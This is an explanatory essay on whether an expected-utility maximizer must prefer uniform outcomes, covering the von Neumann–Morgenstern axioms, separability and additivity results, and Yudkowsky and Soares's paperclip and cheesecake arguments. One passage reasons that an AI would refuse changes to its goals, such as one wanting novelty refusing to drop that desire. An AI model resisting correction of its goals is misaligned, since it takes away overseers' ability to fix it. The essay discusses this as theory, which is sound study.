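# Must a coherent expected-utility maximizer prefer uniform outcomes?

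## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes and proves

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Some writers have argued that an agent that did this consistently, and had the power to arrange things as it liked, would find the best arrangement of some small piece of the world and repeat it everywhere. Others reply that the theory does not imply this.

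An agent has a hundred identical empty rooms to furnish. Of all the ways to furnish a single room, it likes a library best. It might still prefer a mix of libraries, workshops and music rooms to a hundred copies of that library, because it wants the building to have different things in it. Whether that preference is coherent depends on what coherence requires, and the usual account of that is a theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

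### The four axioms

The theorem starts from a set of outcomes, which are the things the agent's preferences ultimately rank. An outcome can be as small as a piece of fruit or as large as the whole history of a world. A lottery is a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, with a probability for each. For example, {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, in which case the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the final probability of each outcome. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, called reduction.

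A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that it is indifferent. The conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), except that independence has the strict form now common in textbooks.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Faced with a library and a workshop, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It never finds the two beyond comparison.
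- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that likes libraries at least as much as workshops, and workshops at least as much as music rooms, likes libraries at least as much as music rooms.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. If the workshop comes in the middle, some gamble between a library and a music room is exactly as good as a workshop for certain.
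- Independence: if A ≻ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≻ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p above 0. Suppose a coin will settle the matter. On tails the agent gets a music room regardless, and on heads it gets whichever of a library and a workshop it picked beforehand. If it prefers libraries to workshops it should pick the library, whatever it thinks of music rooms.

Each of these is open to dispute. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent has, and doesn't require it to have one about every pair of options. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules. Continuity can look wrong when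 one outcome is terrible, since few people think they would accept any chance of death for $10. Yet the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

A common defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than if it had refused them all. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a new professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The professor starts with the full professorship, pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back, ending up with the original job and $60 less. An agent that knew all the offers in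 advance would stop after the first swap, so a convincing argument needs a sequence that exploits even that agent, and the book constructs one. It defends completeness and independence in a similar way, but for continuity it offers only something close to a money pump.

### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

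EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of the lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a > 0, much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show how to assign utilities. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The agent then compares Bangkok for certain with a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that some chance will make the agent indifferent. If that chance is three quarters, the utility of Bangkok is ¾. If we instead gave Amsterdam a utility of 1 and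 Cardiff a utility of 5, Bangkok's would be 4, which is again three quarters of the way up the scale.

Independence extends the scale from single outcomes to lotteries. Consider an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and the three-quarters gamble, so by independence (together with the other axioms) it is also indifferent to replacing Bangkok with that gamble in the lottery. The result is a ½ × ¾ = ⅜ chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is also ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = ⅜. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best outcome the higher chance.

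The agent's preferences among lotteries give the utility numbers their meaning. A ranking of outcomes fixes only their order, which is not enough to compare expected values. Suppose one pair of prizes has the numbers 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four prizes, but the second pair now averages 5. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities cannot be changed this way, because they represent how the agent trades one risk against another. They do not measure pleasure or satisfaction. The agent need not calculate with them, since the theorem establishes only that its preferences look as if it did.

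### Chances and parts

The proof doesn't use any facts about what an outcome consists of. It would work the same way if Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were replaced by three kinds of fruit. Whoever applies the theorem has to choose the set of outcomes.

The outcomes in the hundred-room example can be defined in at least two ways. If they are furnishings for one room, u ranks libraries, workshops and music rooms, and the theorem includes no rule for combining the values of a hundred rooms. If they are complete buildings, there are 3¹⁰⁰ of them with three furnishings available, roughly 5 followed by 47 zeros, and u assigns a number to each. Similarly, on a larger scale, an outcome might be a world-configuration (a complete arrangement of everything that exists at one time) or a history (a complete sequence of what happens from beginning to end).

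Outcomes this large have parts that exist together, such as rooms, days, places, people or experiences. An outcome is uniform if every part that could differ is filled with the same thing, as in the hundred libraries. Deriving a preference for the libraries from the theorem requires some link between the value of a building and the value of its rooms.

The most important link here is separability. An agent's preferences are separable when its ranking of the options for some parts does not depend on what the other parts are like. *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains this with flats for rent. The parts in that example are the features of one flat, but the mathematics is the same. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of options for each single feature stays the same whatever the other features are. For example, someone might always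 prefer lower rent when size and location are equal. The same person might still prefer 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach when both cost £500, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. Their ranking of combinations of size and location then depends on price. Strong separability rules this out by requiring the ranking of any combination of features to stay the same whatever the remaining features are. From here on, "separable" without qualification means strongly separable.

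An agent that values variety can easily fail even the weak test, because it may want the last room to be a workshop when the other ninety-nine are libraries, and a library when they are workshops.

Utility is additive when the utility of the whole is a sum of one number for each part. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences can be represented by an additive utility function if and only if they are strongly separable. The result requires at least three parts that matter to the agent, and a further technical condition when there are too many possible combinations to list.

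There are therefore two sums, and they look alike:

| | Sum over chances | Sum over coexisting parts |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ) | U(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) |
| Each term stands for | a possible outcome, only one of which will happen | a part of one outcome, alongside all the others |
| Basis | the four axioms | separable preferences over the parts |

In the second formula, x₁ is what fills the first part, and V₁ is the function that gives its contribution to the total. The functions can differ from part to part. When they are all the same, as one might expect with identical rooms, uniformity follows. If a library contributes 10 to the total and a workshop 9, a hundred libraries come to 1,000, and replacing any library with a workshop lowers the total by 1. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes only the first sum.

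### How economists recognised the independence axiom

The two sums are easy to confuse, partly because the conditions behind them have the same form. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), compare separability over goods with the sure-thing principle, the statistician Leonard Savage's version of independence. Under Savage's principle, a preference between two gambles should not depend on the circumstances in which both give the same result. Under separability, a preference between two bundles of goods should likewise not depend on the goods that both contain in equal amounts.

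The condition on goods is the older of the two. In the late nineteenth century, economists usually valued a bundle of goods by adding up a utility for each, though Irving Fisher saw in 1892 that this could fail. Left shoes gain value as the number of right shoes grows, which is called complementarity, and apples may lose value as the number of pears grows. In the 1940s, Sono, Leontief and Samuelson each worked on separability as a condition on preferences over goods, and Leontief and Samuelson showed that its strong form yields an additive utility.

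Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a form of independence without listing it among their axioms. They applied mixing, as in "A with probability p, otherwise C", to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries. That makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture that contains it. They compared this step to adding masses, where replacing one of two joined objects with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. As Fishburn and Wakker point out, experiments have confirmed this for masses, whereas the corresponding claim about preferences is an assumption that people often violate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hint at a justification when they describe the alternatives in a lottery as "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists", but this reason has no obvious application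 to a hundred rooms that all exist at once.

Norman Dalkey identified the hidden assumption in a little-noticed 1949 paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first statements of independence the next year, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Marschak's paper grew out of discussions at the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute. Nash probably arrived at the condition alone, according to *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016), which draws on letters and personal communications with several of the people involved.

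Samuelson took longer to persuade. He began as a severe critic of expected utility, while Savage, Marschak and Milton Friedman were early supporters (Moscati 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). In letters in 1950, Samuelson convinced Savage that the theory needed the full independence axiom, and Savage convinced Samuelson that the axiom was a reasonable requirement for an agent. By Samuelson's own account, "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'" finally persuaded him. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation of the hidden step, and at a colloquium in Paris, Maurice Allais presented the examples that later made independence the usual target of the theory's critics.

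## The view that a maximizer repeats the best thing it has found

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in two blog posts of January 2009, *In Praise of Boredom* and *Value is Fragile*, that a future shaped by agents without human values would look dull. He thinks that most agents that maximize expected utility would not share people's dislike of doing the same thing over and over, and would spend most of their time on the best thing they had found so far.

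Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean a desire for "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty", where an activity counts as novel if it still has something to teach. The novelty is mid-level because some repetition is harmless. Nobody should want to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would lack novelty, even if the pixel colours changed slightly each round. Evolution may have given people boredom because it made them explore, but Yudkowsky holds that they now want novelty for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in the comments, writing that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and buy a new car every year for the status.

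### Why exploration fades

An agent that doesn't know which option is best has to divide its effort between exploring (trying new options) and exploiting (using the best one it knows). The textbook example is a row of levers with different payouts and too little time to pull them all. A good strategy is to try some levers, estimate how much the payouts vary, and then pull one lever until time runs out.

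Exploring is worth more when the agent has a lot left to learn and a long time to use what it learns. Suppose the best lever so far gives 9 on every pull, and the one untried lever has a 1 in 20 chance of giving 10 every time and otherwise gives 5. The first pull of the new lever gives 5.25 on average, which is 3.75 less than another pull of the old one. But there is a 1 in 20 chance that the new lever is better, in which case the agent gains 1 on every later pull. That averages 0.05 per later pull, so trying the new lever is worthwhile only if more than 75 pulls remain afterwards. If the chance of a better lever is 1 in 40, more than 155 must remain.

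Yudkowsky applies this to a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some of its resources looking for better ways to make paperclips and to harvest material from stars. It would use the rest to harvest and manufacture by the most efficient methods it had found so far. Research would take up a lot of its early effort, but as the discoveries became smaller, the AI would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for a similar reason, since they have less time left to benefit from new discoveries.

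The repeated thing could be more appealing than a paperclip. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who all keep replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, perhaps while machines without feelings search for a better one. *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and replays a single highly optimized experience across as much time and space as it can reach.

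He attaches two conditions to the argument. The paperclip maximizer has a simple utility function, "with a single term compactly defined", and the aliens have no inherent preference for novelty. The argument depends mostly on the condition about novelty. The mind that replays one experience has very complicated values and repeats itself anyway. A utility function that counts the different kinds of room in a building is very simple, but a mixture of rooms maximizes it.

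An agent that wants a varied future can also maximize expected utility, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. His point is that this want must already be in the utility function, because learning to explore efficiently won't put it there. He does claim that the "vast majority" of possible maximizers would end up repeating the best option found, which is hard to assess without some way of counting utility functions. Suppose the hundred-room building has three furnishings available, and we assign a random utility to each of the 3¹⁰⁰ possible buildings. Only three of them are uniform, so the favourite is almost certain to be mixed. If we instead assign a random utility to each furnishing and add up the rooms, the favourite is uniform, barring ties.

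Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice, until the expected improvements had become tiny. Then it would switch all at once to turning the remaining galaxies into copies of the tastiest cheesecake it had found.

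Soares and Yudkowsky state the conditions this requires. The agent's preferences depend on the number of cheesecakes eaten, weighted by tastiness, with no penalty for boredom. Tastiness is hard to work out in advance but stable once learned. They don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake, and think its preferences would be extremely complex. Elsewhere in the supplement, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* considers an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes. They write that by default it would not experience boredom, and if it did, different things would bore it.

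### The premises that yield uniformity

The cheesecake example contains nearly all the premises the argument needs. Four premises are enough for an outcome with many parts, such as places or periods of time.

1. Utility is additive over the parts.
2. The same function V gives each part's contribution at every place and time. A library in room 7 contributes as much as a library in room 70.
3. Resources are interchangeable. The agent can fill any part with any option, and what it puts in one part doesn't limit what it can put in the others.
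4. One option is better than all the rest. Call it A, so that V(A) is greater than V(x) for every other available x.

With the earlier values of 10 for a library (A) and 9 for a workshop (B), a hundred libraries total 1,000 and an even split totals 50 × 10 + 50 × 9 = 950. In general, no part can contribute more than V(A), so n parts total at most n × V(A), and only putting A everywhere reaches that total. The size of the gap between A and B doesn't affect the choice. If B were worth 9.99, the even split would total 999.5, and the agent would still fill all hundred places with A.

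None of this involves a lottery, so the independence axiom does not apply. The agent uses expected utility earlier, when it decides whether to keep looking for something better than A. But the calculation with the levers also assumed that the payouts from each pull can be added up. An agent that wanted to pull many different levers would face a different problem. *Aggregating utility across time* describes an alternative, in which the outcome is the entire sequence of stages and its utility need not divide into a utility for each stage.

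The premises also leave open how large a part is. If the agent scores each experience separately and adds the scores, it will repeat one experience. Another agent might think that a good life needs variety, and add up the value of whole lives. It would fill the world with copies of the best life, each with variety inside it. If values add up only across galaxies, the galaxies will be identical, but each could contain as much variety as it has room for. The two repetitive futures in Yudkowsky's posts, the single replayed experience and the single video game level, both come from choosing small parts.

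Whether a maximizer repeats itself also depends on what counts as the same option. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a game fresh whenever its pixels are a slightly different shade. They would regard their civilization as varied, though human visitors would see the same game everywhere. He also describes a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as a new one until it watches its own code and finds the same few subroutines running each time.

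### Varied outcomes from additive values

If the utility function is not additive, the best arrangement can easily be a mixture, as with the function that counts kinds of room. But an agent whose utility function is additive can still choose a varied outcome if one of the other premises fails.

Even when utility is a plain sum over rooms, the best building can be mixed if a room's value depends on its location. Suppose fifty of the hundred rooms face north and fifty face south. A library is worth 10 in a north-facing room, where the sun won't fade the books, and 6 in a south-facing one. A music room is worth 7 on the north side and 9 on the south. A hundred libraries come to 50 × 10 + 50 × 6 = 800, and a hundred music rooms also come to 800. Libraries on the north side and music rooms on the south come to 950, the highest possible total.

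The same thing happens if the parts are people with different tastes and the agent adds up how satisfied they are. It will give a library to the tenant who reads and a workshop to the one who builds boats. But the agent doesn't value variety in itself. If every tenant wanted a library, it would build a hundred libraries and not count the uniformity as a loss.

However, different value functions don't always lead to variety. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year gives every option a lower value next year than this year, but it ranks the options in the same order. If A ranks first this year, the agent will choose A in both years. Repetition requires only that the same option rank first everywhere, not that the value function be the same everywhere.

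Resources may not be interchangeable either. If libraries need oak and there is only enough for sixty, the agent with values of 10 and 9 will build sixty libraries and forty workshops, for a total of 960. Sites can also suit different uses. Even if a paperclip is worth the same anywhere, an iron-rich asteroid makes a good mine and the space near a star is a good place to collect energy. A paperclip maximizer would therefore run mines, power stations, factories and ships for a long time before it finished.

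The computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that paperclip production could lead to exploration, cooperation, conflict, evolution and perhaps even culture as side effects, so the world need not be barren even if the objective is. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a related view that he thought Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton held. On that view, scenarios in which machines repeat one pattern across space depend on wildly unrealistic premises about what AI systems would bring about.

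These are reasonable doubts about whether the four premises would hold for a real AI, but they don't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A paperclip maximizer also has no reason to keep its factories once they stop being useful, and it will turn even the last one into paperclips if it can. The variety that Arun describes could last a very long time, but only while it helps to make paperclips or would take too many resources to remove.

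There may also be no single best option. If A and B are both worth 10, every way of filling the hundred rooms with them totals 1,000, so the agent is indifferent among them. If it tosses a coin for each room, the building will almost certainly be mixed. But the slightest advantage for A makes the agent prefer A in every room. The options might also keep getting better without end, with values of 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on. Then no arrangement is best, because the agent could always improve on it. In the cheesecake example, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having the agent stop searching once the expected gains are tiny and use the best recipe it has found.

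### Whether every capable agent needs boredom

In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, Tim Tyler objected to Yudkowsky that boredom is useful whatever an agent wants. An agent that never tires of what it is doing can get stuck with a mediocre method and never discover a better one. Tyler defined boredom by behaviour, as a tendency to avoid repeatedly sampling the same region of a space of options while most of it is unexplored. On this definition, any efficient agent would show boredom while it still had a lot to discover. Tyler argued that the paperclip maximizer seems immune only because the example lets it run out of things to discover.

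Work on machine learning gives the objection some support. According to Scientific American, AI researchers have argued that machines might need a boredom module to learn better on their own. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, proposed an algorithm that combines boredom and curiosity. They reported that the combination led the agent to explore effectively and helped it learn a better model of its actions' effects.

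Yudkowsky anticipated the objection in the original post. He accepts that any agent has to trade off exploration against exploitation, but thinks that human boredom is only one way of doing so, and not the most efficient. An ideal agent would explore when it expected to gain from it and stop when it didn't. In a 2011 interview he added that the ideal solution to the tradeoff leads to a future that people would find boring and worthless.

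The 2025 supplement describes how an agent could explore without boredom or curiosity. The agent could estimate the value of information by considering the possible answers to a question and how much better it could act if it knew each one. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that calculation can also lead to discoveries nobody could foresee, such as treasure that a curious person finds by digging up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason. An agent could notice from past cases that information often turns out to be useful for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking from the bathroom, and of digging up odd patches of ground when digging takes little effort. They conclude that exploration doesn't require delight in novelty, and that a superintelligence would most likely explore by calculation.

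Much of the disagreement is about timing. Tyler's claim is about an agent that hasn't explored most of its options, and Yudkowsky agrees that such an agent would try many different things. The machine-learning results are also about agents that still have plenty to learn, so they don't show that an agent would keep seeking novelty once it had little left to learn.

How soon that happens depends on the world. If the levers' payouts drift over time, an agent has to keep checking the other levers, because the best one this year may be a poor one next year. It would also have to keep exploring if rivals adapted to its methods. Some questions, such as how best to spread through a galaxy, might also take a very long time to answer. The cheesecake example rules out drift by assuming that tastiness stays the same once learned. Without that assumption, exploration might never fade completely, though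 it could shrink to a small share of the agent's effort.

An agent could explore forever without valuing variety for its own sake. If an agent that explored only to learn received a complete and reliable list of what every option was worth, now and in the future, it would stop exploring and, given the four premises, fill every place with the best option. An agent that wanted novelty for its own sake would keep trying new things even with the list.

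Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI could come to want novelty in this way. They write that training might mix useful strategies into what a language model ultimately wants, much as evolution did with people. They add that an AI with a basic drive of curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is less convincing if the AI values the drive itself. In their own example, an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to turn itself into one that wants happiness, because it can foresee that the result would be fewer cubes. The same reasoning suggests that an AI that wanted novelty would refuse to give up that desire, because it could foresee just as easily that it would end up with less novelty.

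## The view that the axioms leave variety open

An agent that wants novelty for its own sake can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. On this view, the axioms restrict how an agent treats chances, but the agent can still rank complete histories in any order, including one that puts a varied history at the top.

Any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, whatever its utilities are. The argument uses this direction of the theorem's "if and only if", which is the less familiar one. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) also gives an "if and only if" version of the theorem, based on axioms from Friedman and Savage.

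One can check this by assigning a number to every possible history, whether by careful thought or by rolling dice, and then ranking lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

- Completeness and transitivity hold because every lottery now has a number, and numbers come in a single order.
- Continuity holds because a number between two others is always some weighted average of them. If A has 10, B has 7 and C has 0, a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B.
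- Independence holds because if EU(A) is greater than EU(B), then p·EU(A) + (1−p)·EU(C) is greater than p·EU(B) + (1−p)·EU(C). The term for C is the same on both sides.

None of these steps depends on what the histories contain. An agent could assign utility 1 to every hundred-room building with all three furnishings and 0 to every other building. It could also care only about whether the music rooms have prime numbers on their doors. Some critics think this freedom makes the theorem nearly empty when the outcomes are histories. Their objection is about how little the axioms rule out, so it doesn't help to derive uniformity from them.

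Even if the theorem is really about lotteries over ordinary goods, it can be applied to histories, because ordinary goods already come in bundles, which have parts just as histories do. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, noted that essentially the same axioms cover lotteries over money and lotteries over bundles. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, traces the point to an example by the economist Herman Wold, in which lottery tickets pay out weekly quantities of milk and wine. Economists now routinely apply expected utility to several goods at once. An example with two goods, or two days, is enough to show how an agent can satisfy the axioms without valuing the whole as the sum of its parts.

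### Two days of lunch

Suppose an agent will eat lunch on two days, and each lunch will be either food A or food B. It likes the foods equally but would rather not have the same one twice. There are four possible histories, where AB means A on the first day and B on the second:

u(AA) = u(BB) = 2 and u(AB) = u(BA) = 3

The agent now chooses between two lotteries, each settled by one toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives AA and tails gives BB, for an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. In the second, heads gives AB and tails gives BA, for an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3, so the agent prefers the second.

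In both lotteries, the agent has an even chance of getting A or B on each of the two days. The lotteries differ only in how the first day's lunch is paired with the second's.

An additive agent must be indifferent. If V₁ and V₂ give the contributions of the two days, the lotteries are worth:

- Same food twice: ½[V₁(A) + V₂(A)] + ½[V₁(B) + V₂(B)]
- Different foods: ½[V₁(A) + V₂(B)] + ½[V₁(B) + V₂(A)]

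Both lines contain the same four terms, each multiplied by a half, so they are equal for any V₁ and V₂.

Independence supports the agent's preference, even though whether the agent wants B on the second day depends on what it ate on the first. The axiom is about replacing one whole outcome in a lottery with another. The agent prefers AB to AA, so replacing AA with AB in the first lottery must improve it, and the expected utility rises from 2 to 2.5. The agent also prefers BA to BB, so replacing BB with BA must improve the lottery again, to 3. If the agent preferred the varied histories but was indifferent between the two coin tosses, it would violate the axioms.

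*Separability* gives the more familiar example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. Whether they want wine on a particular day depends on whether they have it on nearby days. The chapter concludes that separability over time doesn't look plausible as a general requirement of rationality.

It also suggests that when preferences are not separable, the list of parts may leave out something the agent fundamentally wants. In the lunch example, we could count 1 for each lunch and another 1 if the lunches differ. This gives 2 for AA and 3 for AB, and the utility is a sum again. But the extra term depends on how the two days compare, so neither day contributes it alone. The argument that a maximizer repeats the best thing requires a sum in which each day or place is scored independently of the others, so it fails when the sum includes a term for variety.

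### When an agent can ignore how the parts go together

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, showed that an agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is additive if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each part the same probabilities, however the parts are combined. As in the lunch example, an additive agent is indifferent because its expected utility depends only on the probabilities for each part.

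With two parts, the proof takes a few lines. Pick any outcome (r₁, r₂) as a reference point and give it a utility of 0. For any other outcome (x₁, x₂), compare these lotteries:

- an even chance of (x₁, x₂) or (r₁, r₂)
- an even chance of (x₁, r₂) or (r₁, x₂)

The first part is x₁ or r₁ with equal probability in both lotteries, and the second part is x₂ or r₂ with equal probability. By Fishburn's condition, the agent is indifferent. Doubling both expected utilities gives:

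u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂)

On the right, the first term depends only on x₁ and the second only on x₂, so the utility is the sum of two numbers, one for each part. With more than two parts, we can split them off one at a time in the same way. The parts needn't be quantities, so the result covers lunches and rooms as well as money.

An agent might try to ignore how the parts go together without adding them up. Selden has an example with two goods. To evaluate a lottery, the agent takes the average square root of the amount of each good, then multiplies the two averages. Consider two lotteries, with the amount of the first good listed first:

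- An even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 0.25) is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125.
- An even chance of (1, 2.56) or (2.25, 0.04) is worth 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125.

The agent is indifferent. Now suppose that another coin is tossed first, and on tails the agent gets (0.25, 0.25) instead of playing the lottery. The first option is now worth 1 × 0.625 = 0.625 and the second 0.875 × 0.7 = 0.6125. The agent now prefers the first option because of an outcome common to both, which violates independence. Fishburn's result implies more generally that an agent that satisfies the axioms and has non-additive utility must sometimes care which parts occur together.

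*Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (Richard 1975) studies a kind of risk aversion that can arise only when outcomes have more than one part. Suppose each of two days will be good or bad. One lottery gives an even chance of two good days or two bad days. The other gives an even chance of a good day followed by a bad one, or a bad day followed by a good one. In both lotteries, each day has an even chance of being good. A multivariate risk-averse agent prefers the second lottery because it guarantees one good day, and this preference is not the same as valuing variety.

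Such an agent might assign 0 to no good days, 1 to one and 1.5 to two. The first lottery is then worth 0.75 and the second 1. If x and y are 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one, these utilities fit the formula:

u = x + y − ½xy

This is an example of what Richard called the negative multiplicative form, since it can be written 1 − ½u = (1 − ½x)(1 − ½y). Of the three forms of utility function he considered, including the additive form, only this one has the new kind of risk aversion. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later extended his results to a much wider range of utility functions.

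This agent dislikes the chance of both days going badly, but it would still choose two good days if it could, because that outcome has its highest utility, 1.5. The lunch example is different because the agent there isn't avoiding a risk. The coin toss between AA and BB gives it a utility of 2 either way, and it would prefer AB to AA even if there were no coin.

In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) considered additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive utility functions, which all combine a separate utility function for each part. They found that if utility can be arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low, then either it is additive or the agent's preferences over some part reverse when the other parts change. In x + y − ½xy, for example, more x would make things worse if y rose above 2. That would be strange if x were money and y were health.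 But an agent that values variety already has such reversals, as in its choice for the last of the hundred rooms, so this drawback of non-additive utilities matters less for it.

### Why independence suits chances better than parts

Samuelson's reason for accepting independence for chances suggests why the corresponding condition isn't reasonable for parts. As Selden explains it, a coin must come up heads or tails, but not both. The prize for tails is never there alongside the prize for heads, so it cannot make that prize better or worse. Fishburn and Wakker find the same argument in Dalkey's 1949 paper, a 1951 paper by Marschak, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about mutually exclusive alternatives.

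HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a history of the arguments over expected utility, illustrates this with two travel agencies. One offers a free ticket to Paris and the other a free ticket to London, and you would rather go to Paris. Both agencies then change their offers to an 80% chance of the ticket and a 20% chance of vouchers for London theatres. This gives you no reason to switch to the London agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but you would get them instead of the ticket, so you could never use them on the trip you won.

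Suppose instead that both agencies include the vouchers with the ticket. Someone who assigns a utility of 5 to Paris and 4 to London might assign 5 to Paris with the vouchers and 7 to London with the vouchers. They would switch to the London agency without violating independence, because "London with the vouchers" is a single outcome. HET Website concludes that the axiom rules out complementarity between lotteries but not between outcomes. The axiom also allows complementarity between things within an outcome, such as a ticket and a voucher, two lunches or a hundred rooms.

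*Separability* compares a guaranteed utility of 10 with an even chance of −10 or 30. Both average 10, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. The case is different for a person choosing between two days of pleasure at levels 10 and 10 and two days at −10 and 30, because they will live through both days of whichever pair they choose. They may well prefer the steadier pair, while someone else might prefer the pair with the high point. According to *Separability*, neither preference is obviously irrational, even for a person who cares only about pleasure.

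Samuelson's argument is questionable even for chances. In another of HET Website's examples, the prizes are a trip to Paris and a film about Paris. You might enjoy the film less if you had just missed winning the trip, so a prize you didn't win can affect how you feel about the one you did. One could include the disappointment in the description of the outcome, or conclude that independence is too strict. But if independence is too strict for chances, it gives us no reason to impose a similar condition on parts, which can affect one another much more directly.

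### Organic unities

Philosophers have a version of this view that doesn't depend on lotteries. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. His best-known example is awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object had little value if nobody was aware of it, and that awareness alone might have little value too, but that the two together were very good.

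In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) introduces the issue by asking how the value of a person's life relates to the value of each day in it. The simplest answer is that a life's value is the sum of its days' values. If Moore is right, we can't assume this. Two lives might contain equally good days and still differ in value because of how the days fit together.

Moore also thought that a part's own value is the same in every whole. On his account, each lunch in AB might be worth 1, and the combination would add the remaining 1. Someone else might think that the second lunch is itself worth 2 when it differs from the first. They disagree about where the extra value comes from, but both reject the additive formula, in which the second day's contribution can't depend on the first day's lunch.

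Many philosophers accept Moore's principle and think it is very important for ethics. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* argues that it is doubtful, partly by examining Moore's isolation method, in which we judge a thing's value by imagining that it exists alone. A sceptic could also explain many apparent organic unities by saying that we have left out a part. Perhaps B tastes better the day after A. The second lunch would then be a better experience, we could still add up the values of the experiences, and variety would be valuable only as a way of getting better lunches.

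This explanation works well for lunches but less well for someone who thinks a world with many kinds of things in it is better even if nobody ever compares them. In that case no individual experience improves, so the only obvious missing part to add is the variety itself.

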